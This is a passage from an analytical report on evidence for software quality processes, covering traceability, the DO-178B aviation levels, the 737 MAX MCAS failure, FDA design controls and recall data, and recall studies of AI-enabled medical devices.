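But the experiment shows only that links help people who already have them. It did not measure the effort of creating links and keeping them up to date, and its tasks were not about safety. Participants also sketched their solutions on paper, which kept the focus on understanding the problem rather than on programming skill. At work they would have run their code, and some wrong solutions would have failed immediately, so the gap in correctness might be smaller.

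In a follow-up study, Rempel and Mäder examined 24 medium to large open-source projects to test whether links go with fewer defects. For each component, they measured how complete the existing links were for supporting particular development activities, and compared this with the number of defects. Components with more complete links had significantly lower defect rates, according to Mäder's summary in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017).

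Mäder describes this as an effect of traceability, but nobody assigned links to components at random. Developers who link every change to a requirement may also write more tests and review code more carefully, just as factories with safety certificates may already have been more careful. The experiment makes a causal effect more plausible because it shows one way links could prevent mistakes, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in the open-source projects came from the links.

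Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*, reviewed 63 studies from 2000 to 2020 and concluded that the field still needs strong evidence from industry. Two-thirds of the studies proposed a new method or tool, and only three had a practitioner among their authors. The main benefit the studies reported was easier change management, and the main drawback was the work of creating and maintaining traceability links.

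One attempt to gather such evidence failed because the company studied had generally not recorded which tests covered which requirements. Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022), in *When Traceability Goes Awry*, worked with a large telecommunications company whose testers felt that the quality of its products in use did not match the effort put into testing them. Managers suspected that teams were writing easy tests and putting off the thorough ones. To check this, the researchers needed the links between tests and requirements, which everyone had assumed the company recorded. Reconstructing them from the documents took a great deal of time and was usually impossible, so the researchers had to stop before they could test their solution.

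The company in this case could not find out what was wrong with its testing, even though it had requirements documents of 20 to 40 pages, a web-based tool for tracking them and a dedicated test organisation. If a requirement has no link to a test, a manager cannot tell whether it has ten good tests or none. The case does not show that missing links caused bad software.

Legal requirements do not guarantee good links either. Rempel's *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016) describes an analysis of traceability records that medical device makers had submitted to FDA. All the submissions tried to follow FDA's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies, such as missing links, redundant links, and links too coarse to explain why they were there. Rempel attributes this partly to projects often adding links as an afterthought. Links added just before submission come too late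 to give developers the maintenance help that Mäder and Egyed measured. Links are also harder to draw for a learned model, because no particular line of code implements a requirement.

### Aircraft software and its levels

Aircraft makers follow a much stricter process than most software companies. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published DO-178B in 1992, and regulators accept it as a way to show that the software on an aircraft is fit for use. DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, use the same five levels to describe how much damage a piece of software could do. Safety engineers assign these levels, which are unrelated to the CMM's maturity levels, after assessing the aircraft as a whole.

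| Level | Worst result if the software goes wrong | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Each condition in a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to some of those on board | Each decision must come out both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Each statement must run at least once |
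| D | Minor, such as a slight inconvenience for the crew | No requirement for coverage of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | DO-178B sets no requirements |

Higher levels also require more checks by people who did not write the code. The testing rule for Level A, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), is the best-known part of the standard and one of the most expensive.

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after it lands. Suppose they may open only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are at idle, or if a mechanic has switched on a maintenance mode. A programmer types "or" instead of "and", so the reversers will open if either the wheels are on the ground or the throttles are at idle.

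Level C requires one run of the line of code that opens the reversers. The tester runs it with the wheels on the ground and the throttles at idle, and the reversers open as they should. Level B also requires a case in which the reversers stay shut, and they do stay shut with the aircraft in the air and the throttles forward. The faulty program has now passed at both levels. For Level A, the tester has to show that the throttles alone can change the outcome, which requires a test with the throttles at idle and the aircraft in the air. The reversers open in flight, and the tester discovers the mistake.

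These coverage rules can only find faults in decisions the code contains. If the requirement had never mentioned whether the aircraft was on the ground, the programmer would not have written that condition, and the tests could have reached full Level A coverage without anyone noticing it was missing.

Certified aircraft software has a good safety record. Engineers in the field often point out that investigators have not traced any fatal airliner crash to software that failed to meet its written requirements. It is hard to tell how much DO-178B contributed to this record, because airliners also have duplicate computers, trained pilots and mechanical backups, and investigators study every serious accident. Manufacturers publish almost no data on defects in their software, so outsiders cannot compare defect rates between DO-178B levels or between certified and other software.

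The strictness can also delay improvements as well as harmful changes. Rempel describes what engineers call the "Big Freeze", in which certification is so expensive that a manufacturer hesitates to change a product once it has passed. This would be a much bigger obstacle for a company that wanted to retrain a model every month than it is for an aircraft maker.

### Does Level A produce better code than Level B?

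One of the few public analyses of such software covers the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. In about 1996, Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems examined the aircraft's Level A and Level B software using static analysis, which means studying the code and its documents without running the program. Andy German later analysed the results in *CrossTalk*, a defence software magazine, and reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. If this is right, the extra testing that Level A requires did very little to reduce anomalies.

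Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, rejects that conclusion. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, he writes that schedule pressure forced the teams to analyse the code before anyone had tested it. A few days later he said, a little more cautiously, that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification. He also says the teams recorded every kind of anomaly, from potentially catastrophic faults to spelling mistakes in documents.

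Level A and Level B differ mainly in the testing and checking done after the code is written. If the analysts looked at the code before that stage, similar anomaly rates would be expected, even if the Level A tests went on to find many more faults. The comparison would then not measure the effect of the later testing and checking.

Daniels has an interest in the matter because his company works on software safety, and he is recalling work done more than twenty years earlier. He also accepts that some of the software might have completed verification. But he was there, and Martyn Thomas, the engineer who had cited German's analysis in the discussion, replied that the article had misled him. The C-130J data do not show that Level A works, and they cannot settle whether it is worth the cost unless someone can separate the verified programs from the unverified ones.

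The worst program the teams examined had 500 anomalies per thousand lines of code. According to Daniels, the design did not match the requirements and the code did not match the design. The supplier had never written safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The engineer responsible for approving the software on the regulator's behalf rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company. In this case the process did keep bad software off the aircraft.

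The best program had four anomalies per thousand lines. Its developers wrote the specification in a formal notation, which leaves much less room for interpretation than ordinary prose. They coded the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that lets software tools prove properties of a program mathematically. Because this was one program by one team, it is unclear whether the notation, the language or the people explain the low rate. But the result fits Harter and colleagues' finding that disciplined methods are most useful when the requirements are clear.

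### Software that met a dangerous requirement

A clear requirement can still be wrong. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

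On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 falsely indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS, an automated flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly pushed the nose down after the pilots raised it, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading triggered the same system. The two accidents killed 346 people.

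In both cases MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two, and it could act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and deal with an unwanted activation, so it rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A single sensor was acceptable for a major hazard.

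Boeing underestimated the hazard posed by MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and the requirements, design, code and tests followed from that rating. A traceability table could have linked every requirement to a design element, code and a passing test without the error showing, and more reviews of the code against the requirements would not have helped.

Two other controls might have, one of which is change control. During development, Boeing raised the maximum movement of the stabiliser in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration who worked on certifying the aircraft later told the US Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known of the change. A change that large should have prompted everyone who had relied on the old figure to reassess the hazard.

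The other is validation. Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to an unwanted activation, but US accident investigators found that these tests did not reproduce the sensor failure itself, which sets off several other warnings in the cockpit at the same time. The crews of the two flights had to deal with a confusing set of alarms close to the ground, which the test pilots had not faced. A developer of an AI system can make the same mistake by testing how human supervisors respond to one obvious error when in practice they will be dealing with many warnings at once.

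Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its requirements. The new version compares readings from the two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column. If Boeing had only implemented the original requirements more carefully, MCAS would still have pushed the nose down in response to the same faulty sensors.

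## Have design controls made medical devices safer?

FDA's 1978 quality rule for medical devices covered how companies manufactured, packed, stored and installed their products, but not how they designed them. A factory could follow the rule fully and still make thousands of ventilators with the same dangerous design flaw.

### Why FDA began to regulate design

*Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) explains why FDA extended the rule to cover design. FDA traced about 44% of the quality problems behind recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 to design errors in devices including pacemakers, ventilators and chair lifts for patients. In a study of recalls up to 1991, more than 90% of software errors were related to design, most often because the company had failed to validate the software before routine production. Congress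 gave FDA the power to regulate design in November 1990, and FDA published its rule six years later.

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989) describes some of the failures that the rule was meant to prevent. One company changed the transformer in a ventilator without testing it under all operating conditions, so it did not discover that sounding the alarm could trip the circuit breakers. A patient could have lost both the ventilator and the warning that it had stopped. Another company added a clip to the oxygen valve of an anaesthesia machine to hold a diaphragm in place. After six months of use, the clip distorted the diaphragm and the valve began to leak oxygen, a fault that a quick test of the new part would have missed.

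FDA also forecast what design controls would achieve. Its contractor, Eastern Research Group, asked a panel of industrial engineers and regulatory specialists to examine 100 randomly chosen recalls that had design-related causes. The panel judged that proper design controls would have prevented about 73% of them. From this estimate, FDA projected 67 fewer recalls and 36 to 44 fewer deaths a year. Recalls had averaged 359 a year from 1988 to 1991. FDA estimated that the controls would cost industry at most about $82 million a year.

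The panel had the advantage of hindsight. Someone who knows that the alarm tripped the circuit breakers can easily name the test that would have shown it, but the engineers planning the tests had to think of it among hundreds of other possibilities. The forecast also assumed that companies would carry out the controls properly, which Zyno Medical failed to do before its 2025 pump recall. Nobody appears to have checked whether the forecast came true.

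### What the software recalls show

The rule took effect on 1 June 1997, but FDA took no enforcement action over design controls for another year. FDA's analysis of recalls from 1992 to 1998 therefore covers at most seven months of enforcement. In that analysis, 192 of the 242 software recalls came from changes made after release.

The analysis is good evidence that change control addresses a real cause of failure. Most of the defects came from later changes rather than the original software, so a company that tests only its first version thoroughly would miss many of the defects that lead to recalls.

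FDA counted only the software changes that led to recalls, so its analysis cannot show how risky a typical change was. The 192 failures would be about one in five changes if companies made 1,000 in those years, but about one in 500 if they made 100,000. Those 192 recalls were also only 6% of all device recalls in the period, which limits how much better control over software changes could have helped. Estimating how many of them strict change control would have prevented requires comparing companies that practised it with companies that did not, and FDA's count combines the two groups.

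FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014) lists "software change control" as the cause of 49 of the 746 software recalls from fiscal years 2008 to 2012, or 7%. The drop from 79% in the 1990s doesn't establish an improvement, because the 1990s figure was based on when the defect entered the software, while the later codes describe the kind of failure. If an update introduces a faulty dose calculation, FDA may well file the recall under "software design", which accounts for 676 of the 746.

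More recent evidence suggests that changes are still risky. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) tracked 373 devices that FDA approved between 2008 and 2019, along with 10,776 modifications that it approved later. Each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a recall in the most serious class. In 2010, for example, FDA approved a design change to the bend relief, a part of the HeartMate II heart pump. Two years later the pump was recalled because bend reliefs were becoming disconnected. FDA's database does not record whether the change caused the fault.

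Dubin and colleagues could not establish causes for the other devices either. A pump that thousands of hospitals use will probably be modified more than a rarely used one, and its faults are also more likely to be found. But if part of the link is causal, change control leaves a good deal of risk, because all of these devices came to market after design controls took effect.

### Did design failures become rarer?

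A before-and-after comparison needs recall data sorted by cause. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) has the largest recent set. Besides AI devices, it covers 43,100 recall records for other devices that FDA cleared because they were similar to products already on the market.

| Recalls | Due to design | Due to software | Due to poor change control |
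|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1983–88 | 44% | not given | 6% |
| FDA, 1988–91 | 30% | not given | not given |
| FDA, 1992–98 | not given | 8% | not given |
| FDA, 2010–12 | 36% | 15% (2008–12) | 6% |
| Chen and colleagues, non-AI devices | 21% | 9% | 5% |

These figures allow a rough check on FDA's forecast. FDA expected design-related recalls to fall from 107 a year to 40, which would have made them about 14% of all recalls if recalls for other reasons had stayed the same. Their actual share in 2010 to 2012 was 36%, which is strong evidence against the forecast in its simple form. But devices also became more complex and more dependent on software over those years, so design controls may have prevented many failures while new kinds of product created others.

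The shares are also too unstable to reveal a modest effect. Design's share fell from 44% to 30% before the rule existed, and GAO noted that it was already declining between 1983 and 1988. The definitions also differ, because GAO counted the design of components, packaging and labels, most of which FDA's 36% leaves out. Regrouping FDA's list of causes to match GAO's definition, and dividing by all the recalls on the list, gives about 38%. A quarter of the records in the data Chen and colleagues used list the cause as "other" or "under investigation by firm", so design's true share is probably higher than 21%.

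Even perfect data would not show a sharp change in 1997. FDA noted that about 65% of US device makers exported their products and that many had obtained ISO certificates since it proposed the rule in 1993, so some companies had design controls well before the rule required them. Also, about a tenth of the devices recalled each year from 2004 to 2012 had been on the market for more than 15 years, so their original designs predated the rule.

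FDA did not apply design controls to every low-risk device, because the benefit to public health would not have justified the burden. Researchers could compare how design failures changed after 1997 among exempt and covered devices, using the difference-in-differences method already applied to workplace safety certificates, but no such study appears to exist. Although the result would need careful interpretation, because products like tongue depressors and pacemakers have changed in very different ways since then, it would be better evidence than a national total.

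Ralph Hall told a US Senate committee that over 90% of the most serious recalls were "directly related to quality system issues", and concluded that better quality systems would do more than anything else to reduce them (Hall, 2011). Similarly, FDA found from 2010 to 2012 that recalled devices had violated design controls more often than any other regulation. But a quality system covers design, testing, manufacturing, changes and monitoring after sale, so almost any defect counts as a quality system issue once someone has found it. The 90% figure therefore shows that companies could have caught the problems at some stage that the rules cover, but not how many they would have caught by following the rules more closely.

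### Why recall counts are a poor measure of safety

A device is recalled only if somebody finds a defect and acts on it. Suppose two companies each sell ten faulty pump models. One investigates every complaint and recalls eight of the models, while the other ignores most complaints and recalls two. The first company has four times as many recalls, but its patients are safer.

This problem is severe because regulators rely on companies to find their own faults. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. FDA ordered none of them, and manufacturers had identified the problem in 96%. GAO also describes a company whose warming blankets, used to treat hypothermia, had burned patients. The company had no proper procedure for reporting the burns to FDA and had not reported them, so they did not lead to a recall until after an FDA investigator discovered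 them during an inspection in 2023. The recall began in December 2024.

Reporting rules can change recall totals quickly. In December 1984 FDA began requiring manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Recalls rose from about 200 a year to more than 275, but GAO could not determine how much of the increase was due to the new rule, more complex devices or closer monitoring. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers that FDA expected to report problems did so in any given year.

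The same thing happened on a larger scale after 2003. Annual recalls rose by 97%, from 604 in fiscal year 2003 to 1,190 in 2012, and FDA attributed most of the increase to better reporting. Its inspectors had cited 364 sites for failing to report or document recalls properly. These sites made up less than 2% of registered sites, but the recalls they reported after the citations accounted for over half of the increase. Makers of radiology equipment also began reporting more in 2010, when press coverage and public meetings drew attention to unnecessary radiation. Excluding these two groups, recalls rose by 27%.

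FDA has an interest in this explanation, since the alternative is that devices became more dangerous under its supervision. But the timing supports it, because radiology recalls jumped from just over 100 a year to about 250 during the period of public attention. Some of the companies also told FDA they had become more vigilant.

The number of recalls also depends on the number of devices. According to GAO, more than 190,000 distinct devices are in use in the United States, about 15,000 more than in 2016. Even if each device were as safe as before, there would be more recalls.

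Recalls also vary widely in size and seriousness. 24x7 (2026), a magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, reports that the recall consultancy Sedgwick counted 219 device recalls in the first quarter of 2026, covering about 147 million units. Device failure was the most common cause, with 41 recalls, against 24 for software, but sterility recalls accounted for most of the units. The main problem a researcher identifies therefore depends on whether they count recalls or units.

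Counting only the most serious recalls, in which the device has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, gives a somewhat better measure of safety. When FDA compared these recalls with a matched sample of moderate ones, companies had reported deaths in 25% of the serious cases and 1% of the others. Dubin and colleagues found that device design caused 53.5% of the most serious recalls, compared with 29% of all recalls. If design controls work, they should save the most lives by preventing the defects that lead to these serious recalls. But the count still depends on detection. It rose from 7 in 2003 to 57 in 2012, and FDA links much of the later increase to its own campaigns on infusion pumps, defibrillators and ventilators.

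Some evidence suggests that companies learn from failure. *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, which uses data from 2002 to 2005, found that companies with more experience of recalls were less likely to have another. Corrective action should have this effect, but a company that dislikes recalls may also become slower to announce them. Investors did not significantly penalise companies for recalls overall, so the stock market gave them little reason to improve.

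### Can an inspector tell which plants will have recalls?

FDA inspections offer a different kind of evidence, because investigators record the state of a plant's quality system before any later recall. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether inspection results predicted recalls. They analysed 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) from INFORMS, the research association that published the study.

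The results of an investigator's first visit to a plant reliably predicted the plant's later recalls, but the results of return visits by the same investigator were not reliable predictors. Whatever the investigator found, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit by the same person than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

The first-visit result is some of the best evidence that inspecting a manufacturer's processes reveals something about its products. Investigators mostly look at records, procedures and the way people work, and their findings on a first visit are related to whether patients later receive faulty devices.

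Improving the paperwork might not prevent recalls. Suppose an investigator finds hundreds of unread complaints at a pump maker. The complaints may contain early signs of a fault, in which case reading them would prevent a recall. Or the unread complaints may be only one symptom of careless management, which also hires too few engineers and rushes its tests. The investigator would correctly predict trouble in either case, but in the second, a new complaints procedure would change very little. Studies of workplace safety certificates have the same selection problem. The study also cannot compare plants that had to have a quality system with plants that did not, because all the plants were subject to FDA's quality rules.

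A bad inspection might also lead to recalls by prompting a company to disclose faults it would previously have fixed quietly or ignored. FDA found that companies cited for poor reporting went on to report more recalls, and 97% of them had also been cited for other quality system violations. More disclosure may therefore explain some of the link between bad inspections and later recalls, but the study's summary figures do not separate this effect from a real difference in quality.

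Siemsen suggests that plants relax their standards as managers get to know an investigator. The investigator may also become less critical. Familiarity explains both why recalls became more likely and why the investigator's findings lost their predictive value. FDA schedules inspections by risk, so it may also send investigators back most often to troubled plants. That could explain the recalls but does not easily explain the loss of predictive value, so familiarity is the more convincing explanation.

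Ball and colleagues estimate that never sending the same investigator to a plant twice would reduce recalls by about 100 a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel costs. This is a projection from past data, not a trial result. Fewer recalls would be an improvement only if there were fewer defects, and a new investigator might well find more defects at first. Still, the measure is cheap, and the finding is a reason for concern about any scheme in which the same auditor returns every year, as can happen with certification.

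### Judging the company instead of the product

If a good investigator can learn something about a company's future products from the way the company works, a regulator might be able to approve the company and spend less time on each product. FDA tested this idea for medical software in a pilot called Pre-Cert, launched in July 2017. FDA considered its product-by-product system, which dates from 1976, too slow for software companies because they release updates often.

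Under the plan, FDA would first carry out an "excellence appraisal" of each company, looking at practices such as how it managed risk, tested its software and controlled changes. Companies that did well would get a shorter review of each new product. After release, they would share data on how their software performed in use, so that FDA could check whether its trust was justified.

To see if this would work, FDA took products it had already reviewed in the normal way and asked whether an appraisal could have replaced parts of the original file. It also planned to run mock reviews of new products alongside the real ones and compare the decisions. According to FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), reviewers could work with either a simple statement that a company had passed or a detailed report they could examine. A short summary of the appraisal was worst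 because it raised more questions than it answered.

The pilot had legal problems from the start. An expert quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, had warned FDA early on that it lacked the authority to run the full scheme. US law requires an agency to get approval before collecting the same information from ten or more organisations, so FDA limited the pilot to nine companies. FDA could use only one route to market, intended for new types of device, and few products qualified. Any special requirements it set for a participant's product through this route would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. It could not make participants provide more information than the law already required, though they volunteered a good deal.

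FDA had also chosen not to fix the appraisal criteria in advance, because it wanted to learn what to look for, so the early appraisals were too vague to support a decision about a product. FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was not practical without new legislation.

The scheme could not go ahead for legal reasons, so its end does not show whether judging companies would have kept patients safe. FDA did not report whether products from highly rated companies failed less often, and it probably could not have found out with only nine companies and few products. The pilot's lessons are therefore limited to what a reviewer can learn from an appraisal.

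FDA learned more from a company's performance data than from its written procedures alone. It collected about 250 measures that companies used, on topics such as complaints, defects, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update. For example, a written procedure might require testing before every release, but a rising number of withdrawn updates would suggest the tests were missing something. Staff at the least mature companies could show that they followed their documented procedures, while staff at the most mature companies could point to particular cases in which the data had led them to improve a process or a device.

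FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk ones. It still thought appraisals could shorten reviews by covering what a company's products have in common, such as how it tests code and releases updates. But even if a company tested carefully, fixed problems quickly and received few complaints about its heart-rhythm app, FDA would still need results from patients with skin lesions to know whether the company's new app could recognise a melanoma.

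## What do recalls of AI medical devices show?

AI medical devices are the closest available test of whether quality systems work for learned behaviour, because they contain machine learning and US law requires nearly all of their makers to run a quality system. FDA exempts some low-risk devices from design controls, but the 878 AI devices that Chen and colleagues studied were all in its moderate-risk class, which the controls cover. FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025 (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*) and about 1,600 by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Roughly three-quarters are for radiology.

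### Clearance without a clinical trial

Almost all of these devices reached the US market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning that the two have similar uses and technology. The manufacturer does not have to test the new device on patients, as Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The older device may also lack clinical evidence, and its maker may have recalled it. According to Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a third of the AI devices cleared this way derive from devices without AI.

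Design controls require validation but let manufacturers do it under simulated conditions. A company can therefore follow its quality system fully and still sell a model that no hospital has tried. This is reasonable for some products, such as software that sorts a radiologist's list of scans, which hardly needs a trial.

Windecker and colleagues read FDA's public information on 903 AI devices and found that it reported a clinical study for 505, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not mention either for 180. Most of the studies whose design they could identify were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the device on existing records, such as old scans with a known diagnosis. Another 41 were prospective, meaning that researchers recruited patients and then observed how the device performed, and 12 were randomised trials. Lunde found that researchers had evaluated only three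 of the 1,357 devices on outcomes such as deaths and hospital readmissions.

### Are devices without a clinical study more likely to have a recall?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, manufacturers attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance.

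A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" these numbers. But other teams that matched FDA's lists to recalls found similar rates. Lin and colleagues counted 40 recalled devices of 691 (5.8%). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 of 903 (4.8%) in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

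Lee and colleagues also estimated which devices were most likely to have a recall. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies as for other devices (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). If 3 of every 100 devices with reported validation had a recall, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 8 of every 100 devices without it had one.

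Ren and colleagues used the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had described. The raw counts show much the same pattern:

| Type of device | Devices | With a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| FDA's information states there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| FDA's information does not mention one | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
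| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

The 398 devices without a reported study had 30 recalls and the other 505 had 13, an odds ratio of about 3.1. This is close to Lee and colleagues' figure, as expected, because both teams studied mostly the same devices.

The link became much weaker once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other traits. They estimated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur among devices that have not yet had one. Unlike the odds ratio, it accounts for how long each device has been on the market. For devices whose public information did not mention a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. If 5 of every 1,000 devices with a clinical study had their first recall in a given month, a ratio of 1.39 would mean about 7 of every 1,000 devices with missing information, and the interval would allow anything from 4 to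 18. The result is therefore compatible with no difference, and also with one as large as Lee and colleagues found.

Ren and colleagues overstate their findings when they call missing information about clinical studies one of the most significant factors in their model. They counted a factor as raising the risk if their model gave it at least an 80% probability of doing so, which leaves up to a one in five chance that the factor makes no difference or lowers the risk. For a typical device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% when the information was missing, but the ranges around these estimates overlap widely.

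Their method may also have understated the link. It assumes that most of the 30 or so factors in the model don't matter, and so pulls weak estimates towards a ratio of 1. They also held constant the problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If a clinical study prevents recalls by exposing such problems early, this adjustment removes part of that benefit from the estimate. Some of those reports were manufacturers' safety notices about corrective action in Europe, which may concern the same fault as the US recall.

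### Batteries, big companies and double counting

In Ren and colleagues' firmest result, devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the hazard of recall of software alone, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66. A hospital scanner with one AI feature counts as an AI device, and its maker may recall it for a fault unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for short battery life, a broken tilt mechanism, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

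They attributed 85 of their 113 recalls to software, but most software faults don't involve a learned model either. One program could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and another logged blood glucose readings twice. Lin and colleagues give an example of a fault for each of their 40 recalled devices, and in three of these the device missed what it was supposed to find. One could not detect slow or paused heartbeats after a partial electrical reset, and another gave false negatives because its packs of test chemicals produced a low signal. In the third, low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment, and a learned model may have been at fault. The label "diagnostic error" can also mislead, since one company recalled a badly formulated laboratory probe that produced false positives.

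Hardware could also create a false link between clinical studies and recalls. If the makers of scanners rarely run clinical studies, devices without studies will have more recalls because more of them contain hardware. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, but not for hardware. At the recall rates in the table, hardware would account for the whole gap only if about 54% of the devices without a reported study contained it, compared with 5% of those with one. The imbalance is probably smaller, so hardware likely explains only part of the gap.

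The result for publicly traded companies is even harder to interpret. These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing them to launch products too early. But their products may also be used in many more hospitals, which would make faults more likely to be noticed. If a model fails on one scan in 5,000 and each hospital runs 1,000 scans a year, a company whose model is used in ten hospitals can expect two failures a year, and a company whose model is used in a thousand can expect 200. The second company is much more likely to notice the problem and recall its product, even though both models fail at the same rate. Neither team adjusted for the number of devices in use.

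The event counts also overstate the number of separate faults. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one fault in a component shared by five devices could count five times. In Lin and colleagues' data, one device had 27 of the 113 recalls. This problem affects the odds ratios less, because they compare devices with any recall to devices with none.

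Double counting might also distort the finding that 43.4% of events came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are also too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of recalls that are early. Lee and colleagues' survival estimates avoid both problems by counting devices rather than events and allowing for how long each device has been on the market. They estimate that 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year and a further 3.1% in the next two years combined. The risk of recall seems highest soon after release, even if the comparison with other devices is unreliable.

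Recall records also leave out many repairs. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software version updates. The company makes the initial decision about whether an update corrects a defect, which makes it a recall, or only improves the product. FDA can also approve some model updates in advance. Lee and colleagues could not count updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so in their data a company that quietly replaced a faulty model looks the same as one whose model never failed. Because updating software is easier than repairing a scanner, these missing updates may exaggerate the difference between the 2.1% and 12.1% in the table.

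Some model errors never reach the records. If a program fails to flag a small tumour and the radiologist misses it too, nobody may ever connect the late diagnosis with the software. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports in FDA's database for the devices they studied, including 30 injuries and one death, but they warn that voluntary reports may miss such diagnostic errors.

### The missing comparison group

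To estimate how a quality system affects AI devices, researchers would need similar devices from companies without one. Nearly all the companies are required to have one, so there is no such group. Comparing AI devices with other devices does not help. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives a recall rate of 11.4% for 45,182 devices from other specialties that FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023, about twice the rate for AI devices. But those companies also had to follow FDA's quality rules, and their devices have had more time to be recalled.

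The data do show that having a quality system, or at least a legal duty to have one, is not enough to keep faulty AI devices off the market. Chen and colleagues found that 68 of the 162 recalls of AI devices (42%) had software design as their recorded cause, although design controls are meant to govern that stage. FDA's records do not show whether the fault was in a learned model or in ordinary code. Another 11 recalls (7%) had causes related to changes, compared with 5% of recalls of other devices. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign that changes are a particular risk for AI, but a 5% rate would have produced about eight such recalls, so the difference could easily be chance.

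As with other devices, a company may recall an AI device because it is better than other companies at finding its own faults. The recorded causes also depend on the company. According to Chen and colleagues, they come mainly from the manufacturer's quality system, and FDA checks the reasoning.

Researchers could learn more by comparing companies by how well they run their quality management systems. For medical devices in general, FDA's first inspections of a plant predicted its later recalls, and inspections might also predict recalls of AI devices. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues used inspection results.

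The two studies are more informative about clinical validation, because companies with the same legal duties differ in whether they report a clinical study. If the quality file contained everything worth knowing about a product, a clinical study would add little to a regulator's assessment of recall risk. The raw recall rates of 2.6% and 7.5% suggest that product evidence may add information that process evidence lacks, though hardware and other differences between the devices could account for much of the gap.

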